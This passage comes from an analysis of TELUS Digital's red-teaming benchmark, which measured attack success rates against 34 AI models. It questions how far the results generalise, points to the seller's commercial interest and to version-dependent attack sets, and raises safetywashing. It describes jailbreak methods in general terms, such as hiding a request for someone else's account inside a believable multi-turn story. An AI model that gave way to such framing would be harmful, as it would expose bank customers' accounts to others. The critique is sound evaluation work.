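The bank role makes the test more realistic but also limits the results to one application. A model might refuse to discuss shares when deployed by a bank but give out medical advice when deployed by a clinic. TELUS Digital did not repeat the test with a second role, so the results don't show how much the ranking would change.

This is also a problem for customers who run the benchmark on their own systems. An airline could find that its chatbot has a lower attack success rate than most of the 34 models. The chatbot may be safer, or the attacks may be poorly suited to testing an assistant that handles lost luggage.

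The annual-report chatbot shows the difference between a model "as released" and the "real production conditions" that TELUS Digital advertises. It runs on a Mistral model, which the team chose partly for its "open-source performance", and has guardrails that block topics finance specialists helped choose. The bare model's ASR would have been little help in judging whether the finished chatbot was ready.

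### The seller's interest

TELUS Digital sells the kind of test that it used for the benchmark, so it gains if companies worry about the results. Its most prominent claim, that every model was exploitable, was almost bound to be true. If the researchers ran each of the 750 attacks 24 times, every model faced 18,000 tests. Even a model that failed only once in 5,000 tests on average would have less than a 3% chance of getting through without a single failure:

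(1 − 1 ÷ 5,000)^18,000 ≈ 2.7%

The claim therefore does not distinguish a model that almost never fails from one that nearly always does.

High ASRs also make Fortify look effective. In its announcement of the June award, TELUS Digital wrote that Fortify's attack model had "successfully compromised 34 leading AI models". The 34 include the two models that resisted 98.7% of attacks as well as the one that resisted 7.1%.

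The results depend heavily on the tool. TELUS Digital advertised a ninefold rise in critical failures for Fortify's later upgrade, version 15.1, which also increased the number of possible attack combinations from 6,944 to 56,925. Failures rose because TELUS Digital had written better attacks and was looking for more kinds of failure, not because the systems under test had become more dangerous. An ASR always depends on both the model and the set of attacks, so a bank should not compare ASRs from different versions of a tool.

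The company says a crude test shows little, because a modern guardrail will recognize a blunt request for access to someone else's account as an attack and the chatbot will pass. The new version of the test puts the same request in a believable story and may build up to it over several turns. This is a sound argument for better tests, but it also gives customers a reason to buy the new version.

TELUS Digital also tells prospective customers that auditors give more weight to tests against a "recognized external standard". Here the standard is TELUS Digital's own benchmark, which customers run with the company's product. An auditor may still find the results useful, but they are not the independent evidence that the phrase suggests.

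This interest explains why the company would stress danger. It does not obviously favour open or closed models, because Fortify can test either. TELUS Digital also produces training data for developers of frontier models, which might give it a reason to favour one group. Its announcement does not name those customers, and readers would want to know which of the ten providers, if any, are among them.

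Other companies' results are partly reassuring. Cisco and Gray Swan also sell AI security products and benefit from alarming results, but they have no obvious reason to favour the same models as TELUS Digital. Anthropic's models did well in both Cisco's study and TELUS Digital's benchmark, so their good results probably do not depend on one company's methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro's excellent score lacks similar support, because FAR.AI, a non-profit, found the model cheap to break.

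### Whether the score measures general ability

A model could also get a low ASR mainly because it is more capable, not because its developer worked harder on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined this possibility across many benchmarks. According to Conley and Chang's summary, scores on many popular safety tests correlated closely with models' general abilities and the computing power used to train them. Developers could then present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

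Resistance to fixed attacks correlated strongly with general ability, but resistance to attacks that adapt to the model correlated much less strongly. Measures of bias, and of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also correlated fairly weakly with ability.

TELUS Digital tested the models with a fixed set of attacks. It names reasoning and size as the two strongest structural predictors of safety, and developers commonly use both to make models more capable. The safety ranking may therefore partly reflect how capable the models are. Capability can't explain all of the results, though, because TELUS Digital also found that some high-performance models did worse than their predecessors.

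The cause of a low attack success rate may not matter to a bank. If a more capable model detects more deceptive prompts, the bank's customers are safer even if the developer did nothing extra to protect them. The cause matters more when judging developers, because a company could move up the ranking by releasing a larger model with no better safety training.

*How should AI safety benchmarks benchmark safety?* (2026), a later review of 210 benchmarks by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, adds to these doubts. According to Conley and Chang, it found that benchmarks often measure a stand-in for safety, and that developers have incentives to improve their scores without reducing the risk. Conley and Chang's own results give some support to the distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks, since GPT-5.4 lost its lead over its cheaper versions once the attacker could adapt. However, the two tests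 also covered different subjects, which may explain part of the change.

Artificial Analysis plots its safety scores against its general intelligence scores, so readers can see which models are safer than others of similar ability. TELUS Digital could do the same for its 34 models, with open and closed models in different colours. If open models had higher attack success rates than closed models of equal ability, the likely reasons would be weaker safety training or missing filters. If they did not, their worse average would mostly reflect their lower capability, and it should improve as they catch up.
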